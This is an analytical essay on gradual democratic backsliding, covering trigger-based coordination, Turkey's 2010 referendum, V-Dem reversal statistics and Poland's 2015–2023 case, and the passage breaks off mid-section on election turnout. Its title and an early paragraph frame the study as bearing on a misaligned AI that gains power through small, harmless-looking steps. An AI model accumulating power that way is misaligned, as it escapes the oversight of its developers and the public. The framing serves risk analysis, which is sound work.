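# Gradual power grabs that were halted or reversed, and whether the same conditions would stop an AI

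## The claim that gradual power grabs go unresisted, and what would count against it

A gradual power grab is an attempt to escape the checks on one's power through a series of steps, most of them lawful in form. The best-studied kind is democratic backsliding, the gradual erosion of democracy under an elected government. For example, a president replaces some judges, a friendly businessman buys a television station, parliament redraws the voting districts, and after ten years the opposition can hardly win. In *Polarization versus Democracy*, Svolik (2019) examined the 197 times the monitoring group Freedom House downgraded a country between 1973 and 2018, and found 88 takeovers by sitting governments and 46 military coups. Since the 2000s, such takeovers have made up about four in five democratic breakdowns.

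Many scholars think that gradual power grabs are harder to resist than sudden ones, because there is no single moment when everyone can see that it is time to act. The same worry applies to a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend, if it gained power through small steps that each looked harmless. Yet some gradual power grabs by elected leaders have failed. Possible examples come from Poland, Israel, Sri Lanka, Brazil and Hungary, and whether they are evidence against the worry depends on what exactly the worry is.

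### Kinds of power grab, and ways they can fail

Nancy Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, gave the main technique its usual name, executive aggrandizement. Elected leaders weaken the checks on their power one at a time, through votes or legal decrees. The legal route is the defining feature because it lets leaders present each change as something the voters asked for. Bermeo uses "backsliding" more broadly than most, for any weakening of democratic institutions by people within the state, including coups. Somer and McCoy (2026), in *Alarm or Caution?*, use the word only for gradual erosion under elected governments, the narrower sense given above.

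A coup is a sudden, openly illegal seizure of power, usually involving the armed forces. In a self-coup, a sitting leader moves suddenly and illegally to stay in office, or to rule without the legislature or the courts, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. Bermeo counts five self-coups in the 1990s and only one in a democracy, Niger, between 2000 and 2013. The line between a self-coup and a gradual power grab is not always clear, because a leader can spend years on lawful steps and then try something illegal after losing an election.

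Somer and McCoy define an episode of backsliding using the liberal democracy index of V-Dem, a research project whose experts score countries from 0 to 1. The decline must last at least five years and total at least 0.1 points, and the score may not fall by more than 0.084 in any one year, which is the average yearly fall after a coup. An attempt that opponents stop in its first year therefore does not count as an episode.

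Power grabs can also fail to different degrees. Opponents halt a power grab when they block further steps, even if the earlier ones stand. Laebens and Lührmann (2021) set out to explain this outcome in *What halts democratic erosion?* Opponents reverse a power grab when they undo earlier steps, at least in part. Recovery requires democracy to return to its earlier quality, and Somer and McCoy call a recovery sustained only if it lasts five years or more, a standard that very few countries have met.

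### The argument

The case for expecting weak resistance has four steps:

1. Stopping a power grab takes many people acting together.
2. People act together only when a trigger tells them to.
3. Gradual steps supply no trigger.
4. So gradual power grabs meet weak resistance.

A trigger is a single event, such as tanks arriving outside parliament, that everyone sees at about the same time and that opponents take as a signal to act.

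The least controversial part of the claim is that resistance requires many people. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, modelled the defence of citizens' rights as a coordination problem in which each person would resist if enough others did, but none can tell whether the others will. Ingham (2025), in *Institutional Forbearance as a Mechanism of Democratic Stability*, builds on this. Some leaders give up office after losing because they believe in democracy, but others do it because they expect mass resistance if they refuse. That threat is credible only while there are enough "conditional defenders", Ingham's name for people who will turn out if they expect enough others to join them.

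People need a trigger because of the same worry about whether others will join them. When a president suspends an election, everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it. When a prosecutor charges an opposition politician with fraud, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the evidence is real, and even a citizen who is sure it is fake has to wonder how many others agree. Ingham quotes the political scientist James Fearon on rulers who undermine democracy "in steps any one of which is too small to provide a clear signal" to rebel. Bermeo similarly writes that slow slides often lack the "bright spark" that would give a call to action its force. She adds that changes to voter registration or electoral commissions are too arcane to bring out a crowd. Judges and journalists may object loudly to changes that affect them, but the government can dismiss them as special interests.

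The four steps make a stronger claim than either Bermeo or Ingham does. Bermeo hedges with "often" and "may", and Ingham holds that a shared awareness of wrongdoing helps people coordinate, not that nothing else can. The strict version depends mostly on the word "only" in the second step. It is still worth testing because one clear counterexample would refute it, and the details of that counterexample would show what else can bring people together. Counterexamples alone could not refute the looser claim that gradual grabs usually meet weaker resistance than coups do. Testing that claim would require a count of failures as well as successes, which five countries picked because the grab ran into trouble cannot provide.

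### A hundred people

Suppose 40 people out of 100 must act at once to stop a power grab. A coup alarms all 100 on the same day. Each knows that the others are alarmed too, so each has good reason to expect that enough others will act.

Now suppose the grab comes in five small steps, and each step alarms a different 15 people, such as lawyers when the government changes the courts and reporters when it restricts the press. By the end, 75 people are alarmed, nearly twice the number needed. But no more than 15 ever act together, so all five protests fail.

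The coup plotters might still win. If each of the 100 expects the rest to stay at home, the sensible choice for each is to stay at home too, so nobody resists. Ingham notes that this can happen even when everyone knows that everyone would rather resist together. A trigger therefore makes successful resistance possible but doesn't guarantee it, whereas 15 people on their own will fail whatever they expect of one another.

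The arithmetic also depends on the unstated assumption that people alarmed by an earlier step do not resist a later one. After three steps, 45 people have been alarmed. If they all stayed alarmed, knew about one another and acted together, they would pass the threshold with two steps still to come. The gradual grab succeeds in the example because people forget, give up or lose touch with each other. An organisation that kept the lawyers in contact with the reporters might change the result, and so might an election, because it gives all 75 people the same date on which to act.

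Foresight would also work. Przeworski (2019), in *Subversion by Stealth*, argues that opposition to lawful erosion can be effective only if citizens anticipate what the steps will add up to. In the example, 40 people would have to act at the first step because of what they expect from the fifth, which is difficult but possible.

Ingham gives a reason to think the numbers tend to move the other way. Suppose the first step is of doubtful legality, so only 15 of 100 people protest. Some of the other 85 sincerely believe the step was lawful, but the protesters cannot tell them apart from people who would back the government whatever it did. The protesters therefore lower their estimate of how many would join them next time, and some stay home at the second step, even if it is worse. Ingham calls this the seeds-of-doubt mechanism. If it is strong, gradual steps fail to rouse people and also erode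 the trust that a later response would need. A leader who understood this would have a reason to choose acts of doubtful legality.

### Turkey's 2010 referendum

In the example, a person is either alarmed or not, but real opponents of a government disagree about whether democracy itself is under threat, and how soon. Somer and McCoy call this disagreement regime uncertainty. One of their main illustrations is Turkey's referendum of 12 September 2010.

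The government of Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his Justice and Development Party (AKP) put 26 constitutional amendments to the public in a single yes-or-no vote. According to the Elcano Royal Institute's *Turkey's 'Yes' Vote in the Referendum on Constitutional Reform*, 336 of the 550 members of parliament had backed the package, too few to adopt it directly but enough to call a referendum. Most of the package was deservedly popular. It stopped military courts from trying civilians, expanded collective bargaining, strengthened privacy rights and ended the immunity of those responsible for the 1980 coup, whose constitution Turkey still had. The European Union supported the package. It also changed the top of the judiciary, expanding the Constitutional Court from 11 full members to 17 and the board that controls judges' careers from 7 regular members to 22.

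The government's opponents were divided. The two main opposition parties campaigned for a "no", the Robert Schuman Foundation reported. The main Kurdish party called a boycott because the package kept the rule that a party needs 10% of the national vote to enter parliament. Crisis Group noted that only 7% of voters turned out in Hakkari province. Many liberals voted "yes" under the slogan "Insufficient but Yes". Somer and McCoy call these voters "cautioners", who judged each amendment by itself and thought the good ones outweighed the bad. "Alarmists" considered the court changes together with the AKP's earlier conduct and saw a threat that might soon be irreversible. "Strategic alarmists" shared that fear but voted "yes" because they thought a "no" would alienate the AKP's supporters and harden the government. The package passed with 58% of the vote.

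The liberals who voted "yes" had plausible reasons for doing so. *Unpacking Turkey's Court-Packing Referendum* (2010), an analysis that the Middle East Research and Information Project published two months after the vote, argued carefully that fears about the courts were "largely baseless". The old judicial board had been a closed circle of senior judges who promoted people like themselves, and the new one would include members elected by judges and prosecutors across the country. Only two seats on the Constitutional Court were open to new appointees straight away.

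Two accurate descriptions of the same change can give very different impressions. Bermeo, writing six years later, lists among the signs of aggrandizement that the president could now name 14 of the court's 17 judges. MERIP points out that under the old rules the president had appointed all of them, from lists that mostly came from the judiciary, so the president's share had gone down.

Later events favour those who warned that the 2010 referendum was a power grab. Bermeo reports that a 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the judicial board directly, and that more than 3,000 sitting judges lost their posts within six months. But a defender of the "yes" vote could say that the referendum itself was not a power grab, because this took a separate law four years later. Voters in 2010 had no way to settle the question.

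The Turkish case also shows that an event can be widely noticed without becoming a trigger. MERIP describes court-packing as the most hotly debated issue in the Turkish press before the referendum. Opponents had a single event on a known date, but they didn't agree on what it meant, whereas the meaning of a coup is clear.

Caution was not foolish either. In *When Does Backsliding Lead to Breakdown?*, Cleary and Öztürk (2022) argue that the opposition risks two serious mistakes. Opponents who treat the first of many steps as a one-off lose the chance to stop the process early, but overreacting to a one-off wastes their strength and may provoke the very thing they fear. Comparing five countries, Cleary and Öztürk conclude that attempts to force leaders out between elections made matters worse in Turkey, Venezuela and Thailand, while more patient oppositions in Ecuador and, for a time, Bolivia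 helped democratic institutions to survive. A lack of protest is therefore poor evidence that opponents have given up, since some may be waiting for the next election.

### What a counterexample needs

The claim that gradual power grabs go unresisted would already be false if it meant only that protests stay small. Beissinger (2025), in *Civil Society Resistance to Democratic Backsliding*, lists some of the largest protests of recent times, all under backsliding governments: between 3 and 5.5 million people at the Women's March in the United States in January 2017, a million in Seoul during the campaign against President Park Geun-hye, and up to half a million in Romania. But of the 24 backsliding democracies in Beissinger's sample, nearly all of those whose leaders were still in place at the end of 2022 had also seen large protests. To count against the claim, resistance should therefore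 at least block or undo a step that the government wanted to keep.

Many of these crowds also had something close to a trigger. Romanians protested against an attempt to weaken anti-corruption rules, and more than 400,000 Poles protested in 2020 after a court ruling banned nearly all abortions. Both protests followed a specific event that affected something people cared about directly, which fits the claim rather well.

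Svolik suggests that triggers may matter less than is usually supposed. Voters in Turkey and Hungary had years of loud warnings from the opposition and the press, and several elections in which to act on them. Svolik argues that they saw the erosion but put up with it because the alternative was to vote for a party they detested. In survey experiments in Turkey, Venezuela and the United States, Svolik and colleagues asked people to choose between two invented candidates, some of whom were randomly assigned an undemocratic proposal. Such a proposal reduced a candidate's vote share by up to 35%, but the loss was smaller when the two candidates were far apart on policy or party.

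Suppose all 100 people see the power grab on the same day, but 65 prefer the leader's policies to anything the opposition offers. Only 35 are left to resist, and the grab succeeds even though everyone saw it. The experiments used invented candidates, not real elections, and they cannot show how much of the silence in Turkey or Hungary came from partisanship and how much from confusion. But they do mean that people can resist without a trigger simply because a leader has become unpopular, and that a missing trigger does not explain every failure to resist.

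A true counterexample, then, needs a gradual grab, real resistance in the sense just given, and no trigger. The last condition is the hardest to apply, because something always happens shortly before resistance starts. If any such event can count as the trigger, the claim can never be wrong. An event should count only if an observer could have identified it as alarming before anyone knew how people would respond, for example because it was openly illegal or far larger than the steps before it. A case with that kind of trigger is consistent with the second step of the argument but counts against the third, because the grab did not stay gradual.

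The five cases differ on this point. In Poland, the Law and Justice party took control of the constitutional court after 2015 and lost its parliamentary majority in the October 2023 election. In Israel, Benjamin Netanyahu's government moved to curb the Supreme Court in January 2023, then put much of the plan on hold after mass protests and threats by military reservists to stop serving. In Sri Lanka, President Maithripala Sirisena dismissed the prime minister in October 2018 and then dissolved parliament, but the Supreme Court ruled the dissolution unconstitutional that December. In Brazil, Jair Bolsonaro attacked the courts and the voting system during his term as president, lost the 2022 election and failed to hold on to power. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán rewrote the constitution and the electoral rules after 2010 and governed until April 2026, when he lost to Péter Magyar, who came from Orbán's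 own party.

Supporters of all five leaders deny that there was a power grab. Law and Justice voters speak of reforming a judiciary that answered to nobody, and Netanyahu's supporters speak of returning power from unelected judges to elected politicians. Sirisena maintained that the constitution allowed what he did. Bolsonaro's followers say that it was the judges who overreached, and Orbán's supporters point to his four election victories in a row. Somer and McCoy find that governments that erode democracy elsewhere also generally present themselves as improving it, by rooting out a corrupt establishment or a "deep state". Their criticism of the establishment is sometimes justified, as the old Turkish judicial board shows. A case can still count as a gradual power grab, because the definition depends on what the steps did to the checks on a leader's power, even if the leader sincerely believed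 that those checks should be removed.

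## How often gradual power grabs are stopped, and how long recoveries last

Cases like these five could be rare or common, and published estimates support either view. One group of researchers finds that about 70% of recent declines in democracy turned around. Another finds that only four of 25 backsliding countries returned to where they started. A third finds that nearly 90% of recent recoveries failed within five years. All three groups use V-Dem's scores, so their results differ mostly because they count different things.

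### V-Dem's U-turns

Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), in *When Autocratization is Reversed*, searched the years from 1900 to 2022 for what V-Dem now calls U-turns, in which a country becomes much less democratic and then turns back. They used V-Dem's electoral democracy index, which covers elections and the freedoms that make elections meaningful. The liberal democracy index that Somer and McCoy use adds courts and other checks on the government. The coding works as follows:

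1. A decline starts when the score falls by at least 0.01 in a year, and it counts only if the total fall reaches 0.10.
2. It ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.10 over five years, or when five years pass without a change of 0.01.
3. A rise of at least 0.10 must then begin within five years of the decline's last year. Nord and colleagues admit that this limit is arbitrary, but it gives most countries time to hold an election.
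4. If the final score is within 0.10 of the original one, the country has returned to roughly its old level.

These rules don't require the new score to last for any minimum time. Argentina counts as making full U-turns in 1950–1960, 1962–1964 and 1966–1974, although a coup took place two years after each one ended.

Of the 204 declines that had finished by 2022, 98 (48%) turned around. Nord (2025), using data to 2023, counts 102 of 198 (52%). The rate was 42% before 1994 and 70% afterwards (32 of 46). In 91 of the 98 turnarounds, the country returned to roughly its old level or higher. On average, the score fell for about three years and stayed flat for a little over two, so the recovery began about five years after the decline did.

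Angeloni (2024) wrote in a newsletter piece, *How democracy survives around the world*, that 70% of countries with recent backsliding "ultimately resisted and defeated authoritarianism." That figure covers only finished declines, and another 40 were still under way at the end of 2022. The recent rate will drop to 37% if none of those 40 is reversed and rise to 84% if all of them are.

Many of the 98 turnarounds also had nothing to do with gradual power grabs. They include Denmark's recovery from German occupation and Turkey's from the 1980 coup, and more than half began in countries that were already autocracies. The average decline was 0.24 points in 2.9 years, or about 0.08 a year. That is roughly the speed Somer and McCoy associate with coups, and 2.9 years is shorter than their five-year minimum. The comparison is loose because the two indices differ, but the typical turnaround is clearly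 a recovery from a fairly abrupt decline.

V-Dem's *U-turns*, a January 2025 policy brief by Nord and Staffan Lindberg, is more relevant because it covers only declines that began in democracies. It counts 99 of these since 1900, 64 of them since 1994. Among the 49 recent declines with a known outcome, democracy broke down in 41, meaning that the country became an autocracy, though often one that still held elections. Democracy later returned through a U-turn in 42% of the recent declines. Since 1900, only nine democracies have gone through such a decline without breaking down, eight of them in the last 30 years.

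Democracies that make a U-turn have usually become autocracies before recovering. These recoveries are encouraging for people living under a new autocracy, but they are weak evidence that opponents can stop a power grab while the courts and elections still work.

Nord and Lindberg also conclude that opponents need to act early, ideally within one electoral cycle. They add that, with the possible exception of Bolivia, no democracy that broke down has regained its former level after a decline of more than ten years. The advice is probably sound, but the averages behind it are partly circular, because stopping a decline early is what makes it short. Hungary will be a good test of the ten-year pattern, since its decline had lasted at least 14 years.

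### Four recoveries in 25 countries

Somer and McCoy look only at slow declines and require a full return to the original score, whereas V-Dem accepts a return to within 0.10 of it. Somer had worked on the criteria earlier with Alper Yılmaz in *Old Autocracy or Something New?* (2023), because existing measures missed what is distinctive about gradual erosion.

Somer and McCoy report that democracy has eroded in 25 countries since 1990. Four of them, Czechia, Guatemala, Poland and Sri Lanka, had regained their earlier quality of democracy. Democracy was still eroding in nine, and six had only recently begun to recover. The other six, including Moldova and Serbia, had begun to recover but then started eroding democracy again, which Somer and McCoy call an arrested reversal.

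Only Sri Lanka had sustained its recovery for five years. Czechia's recovery was already in doubt, because in 2025 voters had returned to power Andrej Babiš, under whom democracy had eroded earlier.

The appendix differs slightly from these totals. It lists 25 episodes in 24 countries (Nicaragua appears twice) and also labels Brazil and Ecuador as recovering, which would make six recoveries instead of four. Neither difference changes the overall picture much.

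The paper came out on 8 April 2026, four days before Hungary's election, so its list of nine countries still eroding includes Hungary. Orbán's defeat does not by itself mean that Hungary has recovered. Hungary's score fell from 0.676 in 2010 to 0.318 in 2024, and it would have to more than double to return to its 2010 level.

Sri Lanka's success is also less impressive than it sounds, because its score recovered to only 0.341. Poland's score never fell below 0.417, even during its decline. The appendix dates Sri Lanka's decline to 2002–2009 and its recovery to 2015, the year Mahinda Rajapaksa lost the presidency to Maithripala Sirisena. The entry therefore doesn't reflect the defeat of Sirisena's own power grab in 2018, which happened during the "sustained recovery".

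### Why recent recoveries rarely last

Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr (2025), in *The Myth of Democratic Resilience*, took the turnarounds that Nord and colleagues had identified and asked which ones lasted. They excluded countries that did not end up as democracies. This removed many cases, because 36 of the 68 turnarounds that restored roughly the old score began and ended below 0.5, the study's cut-off for democracy.

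That left 19 turnarounds before 1994 and 21 after. A turnaround counted as enduring if the score fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. About 82% of the earlier turnarounds endured. Only two of the later ones did, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries stopped being democracies in the sixth year.

The test is rather hard for recent cases to pass. Five of the 21 turnarounds ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to tell whether they would last. Leaving them out gives two successes in 16, which hardly changes the result. A turnaround that ended in 2019 could also have failed by 2022, but not enough time had passed for it to count as a success. The 0.05 limit is half the fall that V-Dem requires to count a decline, so some of the failures may be fairly small slips. Still, these problems would have to be very large to close the gap between 82% and about 10%.

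Bianchi and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that the old government's people and laws remain in place. Under Bolsonaro, the number of military personnel in senior government posts rose by 438. A new government can remove such people through proper procedures, which takes years and gives them time to obstruct it, or it can purge them quickly and damage the rule of law it promised to restore.

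Another reason is that the winners may like the powers they inherit. Coalitions against a backsliding leader tend to include politicians who mainly want office. In Zambia, Hakainde Hichilema won the 2021 election after the previous government had imprisoned him on false treason charges. His government decriminalised criticism of the president, but later stopped opposition parties from organising and passed intrusive cybercrime laws.

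The last explanation is that international conditions have become less favorable to democracy. Western governments spend less on supporting democracy abroad and put less pressure on other governments to respect it, while Russia and China offer money without democratic conditions. Public support for democracy has also fallen, by 15% in Latin America over thirteen years.

Only the last of these obviously explains why recoveries were more durable before 1994. Military regimes also left loyalists behind, and earlier democrats presumably enjoyed power too. But the explanation about loyalists is stronger if the form of the power grab matters. After a short coup, a country can often reopen its parliament and reinstate its courts with the same people in them. A gradual power grab leaves the institutions open, with lawfully appointed loyalists inside them. Nord and colleagues expected gradual dismantling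 to take longer to repair for much the same reason. If this is right, lawful steps make a power grab harder to recognise at the time and harder to undo afterwards.

V-Dem's researchers seem to disagree with little of this. The journalist Zack Beauchamp spoke to both teams for Vox's *Can America recover from Trump?* (2025) and concluded that their findings were more consistent than they looked. According to *Still 'at risk'*, AlterNet's summary of that article, Nord and Cheeseman agree that today's declines differ from the coups and revolutions that ended earlier democracies.

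A V-Dem team had raised the issue of instability a year before the critique. In *State of the world 2023* (2024), they reported that U-turns made up 18% of all moves towards democracy in the 2000s and 46% in the early 2020s, and that about 45% of declines were democratic openings that had failed. They took the two trends together as a sign that political systems were becoming more volatile. V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026) also used Zambia as an example of how fragile U-turns can be. The remaining dispute is mostly over how hopeful to be about a recovery that may not last.

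### Poland, with two starting points

Whether Poland has recovered depends on the baseline year. Somer and McCoy start in 2016, when Poland's liberal democracy score was 0.593. Kaufman (2025), in *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, uses the same index but starts in 2014, when the score was 0.82. By 2024, the year after Law and Justice lost its majority, the score was 0.62. Poland had therefore recovered completely from the 2016 baseline, but had regained only about half of what it lost after 2014.

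Somer and McCoy probably start Poland's decline late because their rule for screening out coups excludes declines faster than 0.084 a year. Poland's score fell by an average of 0.11 a year between 2014 and 2016. They give this reason themselves for starting late in Brazil and Hungary, and they acknowledge that Brazil would not count as recovering if they had started in 2015. The rule can therefore cut off the fastest part of a gradual power grab, which makes the country's original level look lower and recovery look easier.

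In V-Dem's policy brief, Nord and Lindberg put Poland in yet another category, the rare survivors, because Polish democracy never broke down. They do not include it among the U-turns. Under the five-year window, a recovery that began in 2023 cannot count as sustained before 2028.

Kaufman, like Somer and McCoy, finds four full recoveries, but none of the countries are the same. Kaufman's four, out of 13 backsliding countries whose rulers had lost power, are Brazil, the Dominican Republic, Ecuador and Moldova. As with Poland, whether Moldova counts as fully recovered depends on the starting year. Its score of 0.52 in 2024 was above its 0.44 in 2001, where Kaufman starts, but below its 0.563 in 2011, where Somer and McCoy start.

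### The chance of stopping a given attempt

None of these rates is the probability that opponents will stop a particular power grab, partly because the counts leave out attempts that failed early, such as those in Israel in 2023 and Sri Lanka in 2018. Leaving them out makes gradual power grabs look more successful than they are, though it is hard to say by how much. V-Dem calculates that 54% of democracies have had no backsliding since 1994, but that group includes both countries where someone tried and failed and countries where nobody tried.

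Better scores might not solve this. *Democracy's "Near Misses"* finds that numerical measures conflict on which democracies nearly collapsed, and uses case studies of Finland, Colombia and Sri Lanka instead.

The rates also combine removing a leader with repairing the damage, though removal is much more common. Susan Stokes argues in *How Aspiring Autocrats Exit* (2026) that would-be autocrats lose elections fairly often. In Kaufman's figures, the rulers had lost power in about half of the backsliding countries, but fewer than a third of those countries had regained their old scores. Removals matter more for judging the claim that gradual power grabs go unresisted, because people who vote out a leader after eight years have resisted, even if the next government struggles to repair the courts.

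But a leader's removal does not prove that people were resisting the power grab. Nord and Lindberg observe that where democracy survives a decline, the leader has typically made a serious mistake, such as mismanaging the economy or becoming involved in corruption. Voters who are angry about prices can save a democracy without thinking much about it, and the scores don't distinguish this from deliberate resistance.

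Gradual power grabs became more common around 1994, so comparing declines before and after that time gives a rough comparison between gradual power grabs and coups. Declines turned around more often after the change (70%, against 42% before), which counts against the view that gradual power grabs meet little resistance. But the recoveries were much less likely to last. Neither difference can be confidently attributed to how power was seized, because much else also changed. For instance, Nord and colleagues suggest that foreign backing kept many dictators in place during the Cold War.

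An average is also a poor guide to a single country because leaders start from very different positions. In Kaufman's data, eight of the 12 countries whose governments held at least 60% of the seats in parliament at their peak became autocracies, compared with four of the ten whose governments held fewer. With so few countries, the difference could easily be partly luck. But a government's share of seats is still a better starting point than a worldwide rate, which includes cases like the German occupation of Denmark.

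## An election the government could still lose: Poland, 2015 to 2026

Poland's Law and Justice party (PiS) started from a weaker position than many of the leaders in Kaufman's data. It won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, in both 2015 and 2019. This 51% majority was enough to pass ordinary laws but far short of the 307 votes needed to change the constitution. The constitution also requires Sejm elections to be proportional, so PiS could not copy the electoral system Viktor Orbán designed for Hungary. PiS remade the courts and the state media, but it still had to run for reelection under roughly the old rules, and it lost its majority in October 2023.

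### Unfair but losable

An election is losable if the government has tilted it in its own favour, but officials still count the votes honestly and the government leaves office if it loses. A fair election has no serious tilt. In a staged election, people may choose between real candidates, but the government stays in power however they vote, because it bars its strongest opponents, falsifies the count or ignores the result.

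Poland's 2023 election was clearly tilted toward the government, as shown in ODIHR's *Republic of Poland Parliamentary Elections 15 October 2023* (2024), the final report of the observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Public television promoted PiS and presented the main opposition leader, Donald Tusk, as a threat to national security. The government held a referendum the same day on topics such as migration and the retirement age, and state companies' foundations campaigned on it outside the normal spending limits. Parliament also ignored its legal duty to consider moving seats between districts as the population shifted. The election commission had repeatedly asked it to do so, according to EPDE's *PL2023 Conclusion Report* (2024), which presents the findings of Polish citizen observers.

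But the opposition campaigned freely, most of the private media that ODIHR monitored were critical of PiS, and the vote counts ODIHR observed were generally transparent. The citizen observers found no voting incidents serious enough to affect the result. PiS left office slowly. President Andrzej Duda, who came from the party, gave it the first chance to form a government, and Tusk took office only on 13 December, two months after the vote.

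Court validation of the result was a weaker safeguard than this suggests. PiS had created the responsible Supreme Court chamber in 2017, and its judges owed their posts to the party's reforms. The chamber upheld the party's defeat anyway, but nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would. This makes the condition hard to use in forecasts, because observers can't confirm that a government could lose an election until it has lost and left office.

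PiS may have found it easier to leave office because it still had an ally as president, its own appointees on the Constitutional Tribunal and thousands of judges in post. A party that expects to lose everything has more reason to cheat. This is a guess about motives, but if it is right, the appointments that later made the damage hard to repair also made a peaceful handover more likely.

Some elections are also harder for a government to lose than others. If control of television and state money gives the government an extra five points, the opposition must be popular enough to win a fair election comfortably just to tie in the real one. A large enough advantage can keep a government in office without any ballot fraud.

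### What PiS did, and who objected

PiS began with the Constitutional Tribunal, a court of 15 judges who can strike down laws. It had a real grievance, because the outgoing government, led by Tusk's party, Civic Platform, had rushed through five appointments in its final weeks (Szczerbiak, 2026, *What is at stake in Poland’s constitutional tribunal dispute?*). PiS refused to recognise any of them and elected five judges of its own. The Tribunal ruled that three of the original five appointments were lawful, so only two of the new judges could stay, but PiS kept all five of its judges in place. Poles call the three extra judges *dublerzy*, or understudies. PiS filled further vacancies as they arose, and by the end of 2016 one of its nominees, Julia Przyłębska, was the Tribunal's president.

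Tens of thousands of people protested in Warsaw in December 2015, without much effect. The dispute, which the opposition had helped to start, was about which parliament had the right to fill which seats on a court that most Poles had never had reason to think about. It is a good example of Bermeo's point that some changes are too arcane to mobilize the wider public.

The government moved to control public broadcasting almost as fast. A law that took effect in January 2016 let a minister hire and fire the heads of public television and radio. Private media were harder to control. In 2021 parliament passed a bill that would have forced the American owner of TVN, a large television network critical of the government, to sell its controlling stake. Crowds protested in many towns, the United States objected, and Duda vetoed the bill.

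The biggest early protests came in July 2017, over PiS bills to change the courts. One would have retired every Supreme Court judge except those the justice minister chose to keep. Another would have let parliament, rather than judges, choose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary (KRS), which nominates the country's judges. People carrying candles gathered in more than a hundred towns, and Duda vetoed both bills, but by December he had signed new versions. The change to the KRS survived largely intact. The new Supreme Court law instead lowered the retirement age, which would still have removed more than a third of the court's judges.

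This sequence fits rather well with the claim that gradual steps escape resistance. One very large step brought out protesters, and the government got much of what it wanted by returning with something smaller once they had gone home. The retirement law eventually failed because of the EU's Court of Justice, which could act without mass protests. It ordered Poland to suspend the law in October 2018, and PiS let the judges return.

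PiS then moved against judges who objected. It set up a disciplinary chamber in the Supreme Court, and in early 2020 a law that critics nicknamed the "muzzle law" made it a disciplinary offence for judges to question the validity of a colleague's appointment. Judges from across Europe came to Warsaw to march in their robes, but financial pressure seems to have had more effect. In October 2021 the EU court imposed a fine of €1 million a day, while the European Commission held back Poland's share of the pandemic recovery fund. PiS abolished the chamber in 2022 and set up a replacement, but this did not satisfy the Commission, and the recovery money stayed frozen.

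In October 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal, by then made up almost entirely of PiS appointees, banned abortion in cases of severe foetal abnormality, the ground for nearly all legal abortions in Poland. The protests that followed were among the largest since the fall of communism, but they did not undo the ruling, which the government published after a delay of about three months. People who had ignored the dispute over the Tribunal in 2015 could now see what control of that court made possible. Support for PiS in opinion polls fell from around 40% to nearer 30% that autumn and never fully recovered.

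The last major step came less than five months before the election. On 29 May 2023 Duda signed a law creating a commission to investigate Russian influence in Poland between 2007 and 2022. The commission could have barred people from posts involving public money for up to ten years, without a trial. Critics called the law "Lex Tusk" because Tusk had been prime minister for the first seven of those years. The European Commission opened legal proceedings on 8 June. By then Duda had proposed removing the power to bar people from posts, and parliament later removed it.

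On 4 June a huge crowd marched through Warsaw. City hall, which Tusk's party ran, put it at half a million people. The law was a trigger, since its danger was clear from the text alone. But Tusk had called the march in April, as a protest about prices and corruption as well as democracy. The law made it larger, partly by persuading the leaders of the Third Way, a rival opposition alliance, to join after planning to stay away. Opponents also knew that an election was due in the autumn, and they would have had that date to work towards even without a new outrage.

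### The result

Turnout on 15 October 2023 was 74.4%, the highest since the end of communism. Guerra and Casal Bértoa (2023), in *What we learned from the 2023 Polish election*, note that some people were still voting after midnight. The official results were:

| List | Votes | Seats | Share of seats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law and Justice (PiS) | 35.4% | 194 | 42.2% |
| Civic Coalition (led by Tusk) | 30.7% | 157 | 34.1% |
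| Third Way (centrist and agrarian) | 14.4% | 65 | 14.1% |
| New Left | 8.6% | 26 | 5.7% |
| Confederation (far right) | 7.2% | 18 | 3.9% |

The Civic Coalition, the Third Way and the New Left together had 248 seats, 17 more than they needed for a majority.

Young people made the most striking difference. Guerra and Casal Bértoa report that around 70% of those aged 18 to 29 voted, a higher rate than among people over 60. At the previous election, in 2019, the exit poll had put turnout among the young at only about 46%. Women's turnout was only a point or two higher than men's, and they voted in much the same way, though they were slightly more likely to vote for the Civic Coalition. Voting differed more by education than by sex.

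### Three lists and one majority

PiS won the most votes for the third time in a row and still lost, because Poland shares out the Sejm's seats roughly in proportion to votes within each of 41 districts. Officials divide each list's votes by 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give the seats to the lists with the highest results. In a district with ten seats, PiS might have 35% of the vote, the Civic Coalition 31%, the Third Way 14%, the New Left 9% and Confederation 7%. PiS and the Civic Coalition would then win four seats each, and the Third Way and the New Left one each. The three opposition lists would have six seats between them, as many as a joint list with their combined 54% would win. If the district had only one seat and it went to the candidate with the most votes, PiS would win it.

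Running separately is safe under these rules only if every list clears the national threshold, which is 5% of the vote for a party and 8% for an alliance. In 2015 an alliance of left-wing parties got 7.6% and won no seats. About a sixth of all votes went to it and other lists below the threshold, which is how PiS won a majority with 37.6%. The power grab of 2015 to 2023 therefore began partly because the left narrowly missed the threshold. In 2023 PiS's share was only 2.2 points lower, but it won 41 fewer seats.

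Separate lists can also attract voters whom a joint list would lose. Guerra and Casal Bértoa find that the Third Way, a moderate alliance with Christian-democratic leanings, took votes from PiS. It gave conservatives who detested Tusk, the kind of voters Svolik describes, a way to vote against PiS without voting for him. Hungary's opposition had run a joint list in 2022, under rules that put a divided opposition at a disadvantage, and lost badly.

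Polish opposition parties did cooperate in the race for the Senate, the upper house. Each seat there goes to the candidate who comes first in a district, so the parties agreed not to stand against one another, and they won 66 of the 100 seats. The best strategy differed between the two houses, so the election doesn't support a general rule that oppositions should unite or that they should run separately.

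### Why people voted as they did

PiS's vote share fell more because turnout rose than because the party lost votes. It received 8.05 million votes in 2019 and 7.64 million in 2023, a fall of only about 400,000, while the parties on the three opposition lists went from about 9 million to 11.6 million. Even if PiS had kept all its 2019 votes, the higher turnout would have cut its share from 43.6% to 37.3%, about three-quarters of the actual fall in share. These are net figures, so they don't show how many voters switched in each direction.

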